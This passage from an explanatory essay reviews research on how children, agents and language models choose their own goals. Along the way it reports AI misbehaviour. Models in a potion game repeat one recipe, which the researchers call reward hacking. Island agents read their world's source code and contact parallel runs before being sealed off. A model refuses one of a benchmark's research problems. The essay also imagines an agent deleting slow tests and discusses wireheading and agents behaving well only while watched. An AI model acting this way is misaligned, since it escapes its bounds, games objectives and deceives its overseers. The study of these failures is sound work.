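A follow-up, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), collected 394 goals for a game like *Angry Birds*, in which the player launches a ball at a chosen angle and power. The researchers simulated all 36,000 possible shots to work out how precise a shot each goal required. People's difficulty ratings correlated with this precision after they had attempted their goal (*r* = 0.22), but not before. The correlation is weak, but it suggests that people often invent a goal before they can tell how hard it is, and so don't rely much on an accurate sense of difficulty when inventing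 it.

### Sticking to a goal

People quickly become attached to goals. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, describes an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to keep their goal once they saw the costs, though they had not yet put any work into it. This rules out the usual explanation that people hate to waste what they have already spent.

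Holton and colleagues see three advantages in this stubbornness. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can stop thinking about other dinners, and a housemate can safely buy the pasta. She is also less likely to give in to a takeaway. Finally, a chosen goal can motivate her when its real purpose is too vague to guide her actions. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, people take up a sport for exercise or company, but once the game starts they want to win, because wanting to be healthy doesn't help them decide where to kick the ball.

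The third advantage carries a risk. A player who took up a sport for her health may want to win so badly that she plays on through an injury. Winning, which began as a subgoal that served her health, has then replaced health as her goal.

People may decide whether to give up a goal by checking it against some minimum, looking elsewhere only when it falls short. In an experiment that Holton ran with other colleagues, people worked towards a goal while its value and the value of the alternatives changed. They reacted more to a fall in the value of their own goal than to an equal rise in the value of another, which suggests that they weren't constantly comparing their goal with the alternatives.

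*Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) proposes that people value a goal partly by its momentum, which is progress multiplied by the rate of progress. A reader who is 200 pages into a novel and reading 20 pages a day has a momentum of 4,000. If she slows to 5 pages a day, it drops to 1,000, which is still higher than the zero for a book she hasn't started. In simulations, relying on momentum did little harm when a goal's prospects changed gradually. It would presumably do more harm when they collapsed suddenly, because past progress would then be a poor guide.

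Attachment to a goal can also end abruptly. Holton and colleagues describe a child who spends half an hour building a tower of blocks and happily knocks it over as soon as the last block is in place.

### Inventing goals and letting them go

An agent that invents goals needs a space of possible goals as well as a signal for choosing among them. MAGELLAN used learning progress to pick from 25,000 goals that people had written, so it could not pick one outside the list. Absolute Zero had a far larger space, because its exercises could be almost any short program. The language an agent uses to express its goals also limits which goals it can set. If that language cannot express that one event follows another, the agent can aim to have a ball in a bin but not to throw one in.

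A larger space leaves more for the signal to do, because most of what it contains is nonsense. When Davidson and colleagues drew programs at random from their language without searching for good ones, the results were much worse. They suggest that future versions could add learning progress, novelty or empowerment to the judge's score, which would give something like

value(*g*) = human-likeness(*g*) + β · signal(*g*)

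The first term would filter out incoherent goals, and the second would favour those that teach the agent something. Neither measures whether anyone would object to the goal. In the block-throwing game, the things on the desk are safe only because the game's inventor thought to include the rule that protects them.

How an agent pursues a goal matters as much as which goal it invents. A single sentence of instruction changed how children behaved in the sticker study. Most took a detour when playing, but none did when the adult needed the stickers. An agent repairing a program is doing a task that someone needs done, so it should not make the work harder for fun. Some commitment to the repair would help, since it could keep the agent from stopping to explore every interesting file.

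Suppose the agent adopts the subgoal of making the project's tests run in under a minute, because faster tests would speed up the repair. If it treats this goal as provisional, it will drop it when the speed-up would take longer than the repair itself, or when the user asks it to stop. If it pursues the goal no matter what, it may delete the slow tests. The goal could be the same program in both cases, returning the same score. Having the agent give up goals when it makes poor progress would not be enough, because deleting the tests achieves the subgoal. The agent has to keep checking whether the subgoal still helps with the repair and whether pursuing it harms other people, much as the injured player should ask why she took up football.

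## What language models choose when they pick the goals

When researchers gave people and language models the same goals to choose from, most of the models tested chose quite differently from the people. This matters because some designers let a language model decide which goals an agent should practise, on the assumption that it has absorbed human judgements of what is interesting. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people enjoy, admire or find dull, whereas Davidson and colleagues used 98 hand-translated games to teach a program what a human goal looks like.

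### Borrowing a sense of what is interesting

Learning progress doesn't measure whether a skill is worthwhile. A kitchen robot that followed it could keep improving at arranging the cutlery in slightly new ways and never start cooking. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, combined learning progress with a language model's assessment of how interesting each task is. They argue that simple formulas for interest keep failing because agents find ways to satisfy them without doing anything interesting. People usually know an interesting task when they see one, and they often write about such tasks.

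OMNI keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate on each task, one of which reacts more slowly. The gap between them is the learning progress, whether the agent is improving or forgetting. The language model then reads a list of tasks the agent already does well, along with a few examples of how to choose, and labels other tasks as interesting or boring. The chance of practising task *g* is roughly

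chance(*g*) ∝ progress(*g*) × *m*(*g*)

where *m* is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one.

Suppose an agent is improving equally fast at ten tasks: making a stone pickaxe, and collecting two pieces of wood, three pieces, and so on up to ten. If it chooses tasks by progress alone, the pickaxe gets one attempt in ten. If the language model labels the nine collecting tasks boring, the pickaxe gets 99% of the attempts. Like the weights in the student's study plan, the label sets how much each skill matters. But the label has only two values, and a task wrongly labeled boring needs a thousand times as much progress to get the same practice.

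The researchers tested OMNI in Crafter, the *Minecraft*-like game, with 15 tasks that they counted as interesting. They added 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. The table shows how many tasks the agent learned to do at least 20% of the time:

| How the agent picked tasks | Interesting and boring tasks (of 105) | Interesting tasks (of 15) |
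|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress and the language model | 82 | 14 |

The agent that mostly skipped the boring tasks still learned more of them, presumably because an agent that is good at collecting wood can also complete a task that requires collecting it seven times.

The language model, GPT-3, did nearly as well as a perfect sorter. But the researchers had decided which tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were repeats, combinations or renamed copies of the others. Spotting a near-copy is much easier than judging whether people would care about something new. The experiment shows that a language model can keep an agent from spending time on redundant tasks, but it doesn't show that the model can judge what people would find interesting.

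Zhang and colleagues used a later model, GPT-4, to generate tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen. GPT-4 read what the agent could and couldn't yet do, suggested what to learn next, and wrote the code that checked for success. When the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato. The agent learned more tasks this way than by practising randomly generated ones. For MAGELLAN, by contrast, people generated the goals and defined success.

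A 2024 successor, OMNI-EPIC, extends the idea to whole learning environments written as code. *Is this machine playing?* describes a related *Minecraft* agent, Voyager, which prompts a language model for tasks and stores the skills it masters as programs. Other systems use a language model's judgement to direct scientific research.

### One potion over and over

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tests the assumption behind these systems. Gaia Molinaro and colleagues made a text version of the potion game in which 175 students had chosen freely among six recipes. Five models played it 50 times each. One of them, Centaur, was trained on psychology experiments to imitate people. At every turn, the model could read a record of its earlier attempts. Like the students, it then took a surprise test on all six recipes.

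The last column of the table gives the number of equally popular potions that would produce the same entropy as each player's choices. A player who divided her turns evenly among all six would score 6.

| | Correct while learning | Correct in the test | Repeated the last potion | Effective number of potions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 4.5 |
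| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 4.1 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 beat the students while players could choose what to make, because the models found one recipe that worked and kept making it. Both models had a median score of 17% in the test, which is what a player scores by knowing one of the six recipes and failing the other five.

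Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, but usually got it wrong. In every run, it most often chose the potion listed first. Across runs, it chose the easier two-ingredient potions 62% of the time, almost the same as the students' 61%. These averages make their preferences for difficulty look the same, but individual students mixed easy and hard potions, while a typical Claude run consisted almost entirely of one kind.

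The researchers describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 as reward hacking, which usually means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. That seems a little harsh, because the instructions describe a game about making potions and don't ask the player to learn all the recipes. A player who makes a potion every time could fairly claim to be playing well. But nobody asked or paid the students to learn all the recipes either, and they generally moved on to other potions once they had solved one.

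Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like the students. It repeated potions about as often as they did, had a similar preference for easy ones, and sometimes cycled through all six, as people do when they rehearse. But its test scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points compared with the students' 32. The other models' scores also varied less than the students', with standard deviations between 8 and 12 points.

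### Trying to make the models more human

GPT-5 had played with minimal reasoning, so the researchers also had three models reason step by step on each turn. GPT-5 then made its chosen potion correctly 99% of the time and repeated it 98% of the time. The extra reasoning made it better at pursuing its goal but no more likely to choose the other five potions. Qwen3's repeat rate fell from 94% to 69%, and its test score doubled to 38%. Gemini repeated potions only 30% of the time, less often than the students did.

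Telling the models to act like the university students in the original experiment didn't help much. GPT-5 still repeated itself 95% of the time. Gemini cycled through the full set of potions about ten times per game, compared with about twice for a student.

To check whether the models behaved oddly because they were reading a description of a game instead of playing it, the researchers had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play the students' version through a web browser. It repeated potions 84% of the time and scored 18% in the test. It was also less sensible than GPT-5, since it tended to repeat the same ingredients whether or not they had worked. Trouble reading the screen might explain some of that, as the researchers had warned when they chose text for the main experiment.

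They also replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and then with nonsense words. The pattern of choices stayed much the same, but Claude's success rate while learning rose from 7% to 45% with the acrobatic moves. The rules were the same in both versions, which is a reason not to read too much into one model's poor score.

Holton's experiment on sticking to goals provided a second test. Players fill a fishing net with one kind of animal, and lose what they have collected if they switch to another. People tend to stay with their first choice for too long. Gemini and Qwen3 showed about the same bias, GPT-5 stayed even longer, and Centaur switched too soon. Claude switched in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each. Qwen3 filled fewer nets than people did, despite having a similar bias, because it was worse at picking a replacement. Gemini filled about as many as people did, but it may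 have learned from the original data, which are public.

This experiment also shows why designers shouldn't always want a model to match people. People lose points by sticking with a bad net, and a model that copied them would too. The researchers are mainly concerned about people who rely on models' choices without knowing how much those choices differ from human ones. Any difference is a problem for someone using a model to simulate volunteers in a psychology experiment, but for someone choosing a career with a model's help, whether a difference is a problem depends on how good the model's choice is.

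These results come from small games and older models, and the researchers acknowledge that newer models might behave differently. But the results are a serious problem for the assumption behind OMNI that training on human text is enough to give a model human interests. If it were enough, five models trained on so much of that text shouldn't have differed so widely.

### Thirteen agents on an island

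The potion game has only six goals, and a model can't add its own. *Is this machine playing?*, by Nathan Cloos, Antonio Norelli and colleagues at MIT, provides no list of goals. They gave a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.7 control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent read the position of every object as text, and typed commands to move, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. Thirteen copies each spent thirty hours there with no task and no score. Every hour the island returned to its original state and the agent started a new conversation, but it kept a folder of notes.

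The agents stacked towers, climbed hills, spelled words with cubes and bowled with the rock. One decided to put a cube on top of each of the eleven hills within an hour. Another claimed a record of fifty juggling catches, then checked the timing, found that the cube had never really been in the air, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. A third drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours. It read its list of earlier figures and chose something that wasn't on it, so its notes worked much like a visit count.

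Some agents ran experiments. One noticed that throwing the rock hard produced extra cubes and repeated the throw several times to make sure. At other times, an agent answered each automatic request to continue with a single full stop.

All thirteen started from the same position with the same instructions, but they did rather different things. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the highest hill, one in the second hour and another not until the thirtieth. Four built towers of ten or more cubes, and one never climbed anything.

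The researchers' setup may have suggested some of this behaviour. A file in the folder described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. To test whether this mattered, the researchers ran five more agents without the file and with much shorter instructions, and found no clear difference in the range of activities. But those five still had the two template files for notes. One was for recording techniques the agent had learned, and hypotheses along with what would confirm or refute them, which hints quite strongly that experiments are welcome. Each time an agent stopped, an automatic message also urged it to carry on doing whatever it wanted. So the description of a curious character probably didn't cause the variety, but an agent with an empty folder and no prompting might do much less.

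The choice of model seems to have mattered more than the description. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 had the full "curious" file but did far fewer kinds of things than the Claude agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded laying out a pattern. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time tidying their notes and resting than the Claude agents. However, each model ran inside its own company's coding software, which may account for part of the difference.

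In early runs, before the researchers sealed the agents off from the rest of the computer, some agents read the source code of their world. Others came across parallel runs and began to interact with them. A few worked out that they were in an experiment and took notes on what it might be testing. This curiosity would be admirable in a person but alarming in an agent on a company's network. The MIT researchers recommend letting agents play only in closed, monitored worlds, which they compare to playgrounds.

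### What the agents learned from playing

The researchers then compared the thirteen agents with thirteen newcomers. Both groups used the same model with the same weights, so the only difference was what the experienced agents had written in their notes. Each agent had one hour for each of four goals:

| Goal | Experienced agents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
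| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

The island starts with twelve cubes, which is enough for two towers of five. To build more, an agent must make cubes with the rock, and almost all the experienced agents had discovered how. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores hardly changed. This is good evidence that the agent's advantage came from its notes.

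Another agent discovered that a cube flies much higher if the thrower jumps first. It took 19 minutes to land a cube on the Spire without its notes on this, and one minute with them. The designers hadn't known their world allowed the trick, because a coding assistant had added the rule when it wrote the simulation.

The notes could also do harm. One agent had wrongly recorded that placing cubes on top of one another was unreliable and that throwing them was better. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this claim. The agent that never climbed anything had noted as a verified fact that jumping was useless for climbing, and had advised itself not to waste time trying. It spent most of its thirty hours drawing on the ground. An agent can only choose goals it believes it can reach, so one early mistake may have ruled out every goal that involved height. Learning progress would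 not have corrected the mistake, because the agent never tried to climb again.

Agents given thirty hours of free play clearly did better than agents with no experience. Testing whether free play also beats thirty hours of organised practice would require a third group, which would spend the same time on assigned exercises that didn't include the four tests. If the agents that played freely still did better on the tests, that would be a good argument for letting agents choose their own goals in training. Even if they did worse, free play would have an advantage when nobody knows which exercises to assign, as with the throwing trick.

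### Agents with nothing but a notebook

A year earlier, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) had given six models even less to work with. The agents could only store notes and send messages to a human operator. Szeider told them that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its closing note in one cycle became the start of the next.

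In seven of the 18 runs, the agent pursued a project. One agent running OpenAI's o3 recalled what it knew about ant colonies, invented a search method in which simulated ants leave warning signals, and wrote a program to test it. It had no way to run the program, so it looked for bugs by working through the code step by step. In four other runs, the agent experimented on itself. One predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, did something else, and treated the failed prediction as an exciting result. The remaining seven runs produced long philosophical reflections on identity and memory.

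GPT-5 and o3 produced projects every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 always took up philosophy. This consistency is not surprising, since each model had only three runs and the settings kept the output's randomness low. But Grok 4, with its randomness set to zero, showed all three patterns in three runs.

Szeider attributes these tendencies to training, and thinks they could appear when a deployed agent is idle or has an ambiguous task. But they may depend on the setting more than that suggests. GPT-5 took on many projects when it had only a notebook, yet in the potion game it made one potion over and over. Claude's tendency to philosophize may come partly from a prompt that described its existence in cycles and gave it little to study except itself. On the island, a later Claude model had objects to play with and mostly built things.

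None of Szeider's agents asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after their session ended. This is mildly reassuring, but they had no tools for leaving their environment. In the island experiment, some agents did leave their environment before the researchers closed it off.

A much smaller model was less inventive. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, access to files and told it to set its own programming tasks. The agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs for spotting square numbers. When it failed to record a finished task, it set itself the same one again. It explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often kept rereading the same ones.

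Those choices reveal a weakness in the idea that a model picks up people's interests from their writing. Leap-year checkers are common in programming text because teachers set them as exercises, but hardly anyone finds them fascinating. A model that imitates its training text learns what people often write, which only partly overlaps with what they care about. Nachkov and colleagues suggest another reason for the choices. The model had probably never been trained to come up with tasks, and they think such training could fix the problem.

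Good notes seem to help an agent avoid repetition, as they did for the agent that drew a new figure every hour. But they aren't enough, since most of the models in the potion game repeated themselves even with access to a complete record of their attempts.

### Choosing experiments for a given problem

Language models seem to choose far better when someone else has set the goal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but it tests only the last two. It uses eight research problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts.

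The model under test proposes experiments, and a separate coding agent runs them and reports back. This arrangement keeps programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt has up to 40 hours of use of an H100, a powerful AI chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and took the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. A model's score is

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed

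for both to reach the same result. Suppose the expert finishes with a certain score after using all 40 hours, and the model passes that score after 16. The multiplier is 40/16 = 2.5.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The result covers seven of the eight problems, because the model refused to work on the other one. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Since December 2025, the best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months.

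The strongest experts began by measuring how much the results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1, another of the models tested, seldom repeated an experiment to check. No model came up with a fundamentally new method, either. When Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the final submissions by originality, none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this doesn't distinguish models from people and may mostly reflect what can be done with one chip in 40 hours.

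In these problems, the model normally knows how its work will be scored. For four of them, the researchers told two models only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier dropped from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts had known the scoring method, which puts the models at a disadvantage in the comparison. In nearly every attempt, the models built their own test sets, a subgoal a good researcher would adopt, although results on Opus 4.5's test sets often predicted the hidden score badly.

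Judging which problems deserve attention is closer to open goal choice, and models do worse at it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Experienced researchers had clear preferences on these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another researcher. Most models scored close to chance, though with so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

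Human preferences are an unreliable standard. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with their colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by letting people talk through their disagreements, then keeping only confident judgements and pairs with a large gap in score. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *TASTE*, a co-author notes that it's easier to build tests of taste around clear metrics than around human preferences. Models may therefore get much more practice at the kind of taste that metrics can measure.

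### Given ends and open ends

The results on experiments and potions may look contradictory, but they test different abilities. To choose an experiment for a given problem, a model has to estimate

value of experiment *e* = expected improvement in the score if someone runs *e*

The score is the same for everyone, so a person and a model with very different tastes will still make similar choices if both estimate the improvement well, and whichever estimates it better will choose better. When a choice is bad, the score doesn't rise, and the model can try something else. Developers can also use the score in training to reward the choices that raised it.

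When no final objective is given, whoever picks the goals has to decide how much each one is worth. Suppose a person and a model can both predict perfectly how long five research questions would take to answer and what the answers would make possible. The person might pick the question about a disease that runs in her family, while the model might pick the first one on the list. Better predictions wouldn't lead them to the same choice, because they already agree on the facts. The model also gets no feedback afterwards that it chose badly. A habit such as preferring the first item can therefore persist even in a very capable model.

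GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning was almost perfect at making the potion it had chosen, but it almost never chose another. To test whether it could explore more, researchers could tell it in half the runs to learn every recipe. If it then scored as well as Gemini in the surprise test, it would have the ability to explore but not the inclination. If it still stuck to one potion, the problem would be its ability to plan what to learn.

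An odd preference matters more in a model than in a person because so many people use the same model. A hundred students who each follow their own peculiar tastes will choose many different research topics, but if they all ask the same model, they may well get the same few suggestions. Each suggestion might look reasonable by itself, so someone has to compare many runs to detect the preference, as the potion experiment did.

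An agent repairing a broken program has a set goal until the program works. It can choose which file to inspect or which test to write based on what will help with the repair, and experimental results suggest that current models can be very good at such choices. If the user then tells it to keep improving the project as it sees fit, the agent has to decide what counts as an improvement. It might polish one function indefinitely or add a dozen features that nobody wants. Its success at the repair does little to help the user predict what it will do.

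## Whether children's goal choice can be a standard for AI

A user who lets an agent pick its own goals needs a standard for judging them, and children's goal choice is an obvious place to look. Small children constantly set themselves goals without anyone writing them a reward function, and most grow into adults whose behavior other people can accept. If novelty, learning progress and other intrinsic signals guide a child's choices, an agent that followed the same signals might also end up with goals people would accept.

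The argument has four premises:

1. Children choose their goals largely by following these signals.
2. The signals help to explain why children turn out well.
3. The signals would keep working in an agent far more capable than a child.
4. Goals that are good for the learner are acceptable to everyone else.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each has an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

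### Whether children choose this way

The evidence that children follow these signals comes from different tasks, and the wish for a prize doesn't explain the results of any of them. Eight-month-olds watched longer when they had more to learn, four-year-olds playing hide-and-seek favoured characters with whom they could expect to improve, and other four-year-olds gave up coins to look at a new animal.

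Many of the effects in the experiments were small, and adults had set out the options. A child who goes round a spiral of tape five times isn't obviously following any of the signals. It is reasonable to expect the signals to explain only a good share of children's choices, but that leaves an engineer with little to copy. Children also act on hunger, affection, imitation and the wish to please, and the experiments don't measure how much each counts.

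### What surrounds a curious child

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik points out that people have always faced an alignment problem, because they have children. Each generation has to produce intelligent, independent beings who share its values but can also change or reject them. Caregivers pass on what earlier generations valued. They also give children a protected place to explore and invent new goals, which the children will need because their world will differ from their parents'. This is the best support for the second premise, since on Gopnik's account exploration helps children turn out well.

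But Gopnik's explanation depends just as much on the caregivers. A toddler who wants to see things fall can drop a spoon but can't tip over a bookcase, and an adult can pick her up and carry her away from the stairs. She also gets tired and sleeps for half the day, while an agent can run as a thousand copies and repeat its experiment all night. None of the experiments on children's curiosity described so far measured how the children treated other people, so they can't show that curiosity, rather than supervision or weakness, keeps children from doing harm.

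Perhaps, then, developers should copy children's upbringing as well. Alan Turing suggested something like this when he proposed building a child-like program and educating it. *Formal Raising* (2026) notes that he traced the adult mind to its initial state, its education and its other experience. Bieger and colleagues (2015) argued that a general AI would start out in a fairly harmless, baby-like state, and that education was therefore the best hope for safety. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) proposed building values into a language model's training from the start instead of adding them at the end.

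The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that education alone can't give an AI good values. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12 two paths forward*, he observes that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, and that the animals have often maimed someone. He quotes an older argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that a machine built to maximise paperclips would still do so after a happy childhood, because nothing in it responds to love as a child does. In Byrnes's view, good values come from combining suitable experience with suitable social instincts, which children are born with.

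Byrnes accepts that upbringing matters. People from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and he cites the harm done to children in a Romanian orphanage. He thinks raising an AI in a loving family would probably work if it already had the right instincts, but doubts that this would be practical. He guesses that such an AI might think 1,000 times as fast as a person, though the figure could be much lower or higher. At that speed, in the two seconds a parent took to say "stop", the AI could do as much thinking as a person does in over half an hour.

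*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) compares the structure that nature gives a child with the structure that a language model gets from its design and initial training, which uses an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about kindness. Byrnes's warning concerns machines that learn mainly from reward, and he accepts that imitating human text may be why language models usually follow instructions sensibly. If so, this behavior comes from the human text rather than from curiosity. Curiosity may even weaken it, since models that trained themselves on their own exercises became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

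### When the chooser gets stronger

Curiosity is a proxy, a stand-in that is easier to measure or pursue than the real aim. Children who follow their curiosity usually pick up useful skills. But according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this happens in training. At first, answers that score well on the proxy really are better. Stronger optimisation then finds unusual answers that score well on the proxy but don't serve the real aim.

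A more capable agent has more chances to find such cases. Suppose one activity in a thousand teaches faster than all the others because it ignores somebody's safety. A child who thinks of ten things to do has about a 1% chance of finding one. An agent that considers 5,000 activities has a chance of more than 99%, and if it always takes the activity with the highest score, it will choose the dangerous one, even if the advantage is tiny. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that when a proxy leaves out something important, optimisation will sacrifice any amount of it for the smallest gain in the proxy. For example, an agent scored only on learning progress would accept a ruined laboratory to raise its score from 0.300 to 0.301.

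*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two robots that don't know what their designer wants. One has an untrained network and knows nothing about the world either, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and knows the world perfectly, but has a randomly chosen objective. It would rearrange everything to suit that objective, which is far worse. The paper calls performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between these two cases. It proves that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent pursuing almost any fixed objective about outcomes will fall below that threshold unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what she wants.

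They measure information about the designer's preferences in bits, which gives a rough idea of how little an intrinsic reward contains. A designer who picks learning progress from a list of eight possible signals conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The amount is small partly by design, since Oudeyer and Kaplan count a signal as intrinsic only if it ignores what the agent's inputs mean. The theorem doesn't settle the matter for curiosity, because it assumes an agent that already knows its environment and so would have little left to learn. It is still a serious warning about agents that plan to learn as much as possible over a long period.

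According to the same paper, limiting an agent's abilities by the right amount prevents a catastrophe and also produces valuable results. A child is a limited optimiser of this kind, so her curiosity may serve her well partly because she isn't very good at maximising it.

Developers can reply that they already deal with bad proxies by trial and error. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes describes how they usually train the agent, watch what it does, and, if it does something unwanted, switch it off and change the reward. He thinks this will work until an agent can plan well enough to treat the switch as another obstacle. The agent might then behave well only while the developers are watching.

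People also have boredom and satiation to stop them from taking one interest too far. Someone who has eaten enough stops eating, and a child tires of the same puzzle. A designer can build satiation into a reward by paying the agent for reducing a need:

reward = need before − need after

When the reward at each step is the drop in need, the total over an episode is the need at the start minus the need at the end, because the terms in between cancel. An agent that starts with a hunger of 10 can therefore earn at most 10 points, however much it eats. Researchers have proposed that such rewards are safer because they give agents less incentive to behave in extreme ways.

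*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents with three needs of this kind in two small grid worlds. In both, the agents learned to satisfy their needs without completing the task the needs were meant to encourage, which researchers call wireheading. The limit capped the reward from satisfying needs but didn't keep the agents on the task, even though completing it would have earned more than that maximum in every layout sampled. These agents were simple, and a more capable one might have learned to complete the task.

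Boredom has a different weakness as a restraint, since it makes people leave one activity but also sends them looking for another. Gopnik cites the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, who compares social media to a machine that turns everything into paperclips, except that social media collects human attention. Its algorithms supply something new whenever the last thing gets dull, and Gopnik had to turn off the internet to finish her column on time. If boredom can't protect people from such a system, it is unlikely to restrain an AI agent that is good at finding novelty.

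### Two activities with one learning curve

The fourth premise would still be doubtful even if the signal worked perfectly. An agent learning to pick locks could practise on donated locks or on its neighbours' front doors. If its success rate rises from 10% to 40% over a week, its learning progress is 0.3 in either case. Learning progress depends only on the learner's performance curve, so two activities with the same curve get the same score, whatever they do to other people. Better estimates, a longer window or a signed formula wouldn't help, because they all rely on the same curve.

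The other signals have different inputs, but it is easy to find similar pairs for them:

| Signal | What the score depends on | A harmless and a harmful activity with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | How often the agent has been in that state | Opening an unread manual; opening an unread diary |
| Competence, as task performance | How close the agent gets to its goal | Delivering a parcel; delivering a stolen parcel |
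| Competence, as effectance | How large and how rare a change the agent causes | Emptying a box of scrap paper; emptying a box of someone's letters |
| Empowerment | How many outcomes the agent can reliably choose between | Choosing which of four lamps to light; choosing which of four people to lock out |

Rewarding novelty may even favour the harmful activity, because people forbid or fence off dangerous things and an agent is therefore less likely to have tried them. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, warns that a purely curious AI might explore unsafe areas simply because they are new. Rewarding competence at a task is a little different, since somebody can choose the task with other people in mind, but any protection then comes from that choice rather than from the competence signal.

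An agent that maximises its own empowerment gets 2 bits for controlling the lamps and the same for controlling the people. One that maximises human empowerment would score the two differently, because locking people out reduces what they can do. But this measure can still miss harms that people would mind, such as secretly reading someone's diary, which may leave all her options open.

If the neighbours keep improving their locks, picking them could become the most interesting activity available to the agent. Each better lock gives it something new to learn, and absolute learning progress counts both the drop in its success rate and the recovery. The donated locks never change, so they give no reward once the agent has mastered them. This is a reply to the objection that the curves would seldom match in real life, because the neighbours would change their locks, the agent's success rate would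 fall, and it would go back to the donated ones.

The invariance argument doesn't show that curious agents will usually do harm. Most things worth learning are harmless, so an agent that can't tell harmful goals from harmless ones may still choose harmless ones nearly every time. How often it does so depends on what is within reach. In a nursery, the odds are very good because an adult has already put away dangerous objects such as knives. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a general rule for choosing goals doesn't determine which goals a robot will set. Someone has to give the robot a separate reason to avoid harmful ones.

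### Adding kindness

Hewson proposes giving AI another intrinsic motivation, kindness, which he defines as maximising another individual's reward. That reward is hard to determine. His algorithm has a language model reply to someone, write that person's next message, swap the names, and then learn from the reward it would have received in that person's place. This assumes that the person's reward function matches the model's.

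That assumption is risky for an agent built to be curious. If the agent is rewarded for learning, it might break its user's program so that she could enjoy working out what went wrong. Hewson acknowledges this problem, and also that the method considers only the person in the conversation. If she asks for something that would hurt someone else, the kindness term gives the agent no reason to refuse. The paper proposes the algorithm but doesn't test it.

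Byrnes starts from human instincts instead. *Reward Function Design* describes them as apparent proof that a reward function doesn't have to produce a ruthless agent. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he focuses on two. Sympathy Reward is the pleasure of thinking that a friend is happy. Approval Reward is the pleasure of thinking that someone you like or admire thinks well of you, and in people it grows into pride in being honest or helpful. He would leave out the drives behind picking fights and enjoying an enemy's pain.

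Sympathy alone would be another proxy. Byrnes expects that a powerful AI which cared only about people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this, because an AI that took pride in respecting people's wishes wouldn't want to be the kind of agent that did such a thing. He worries about three ways the plan could fail:

- The AI might care about the wrong things, ignoring some people or spending its resources on the welfare of teddy bears.
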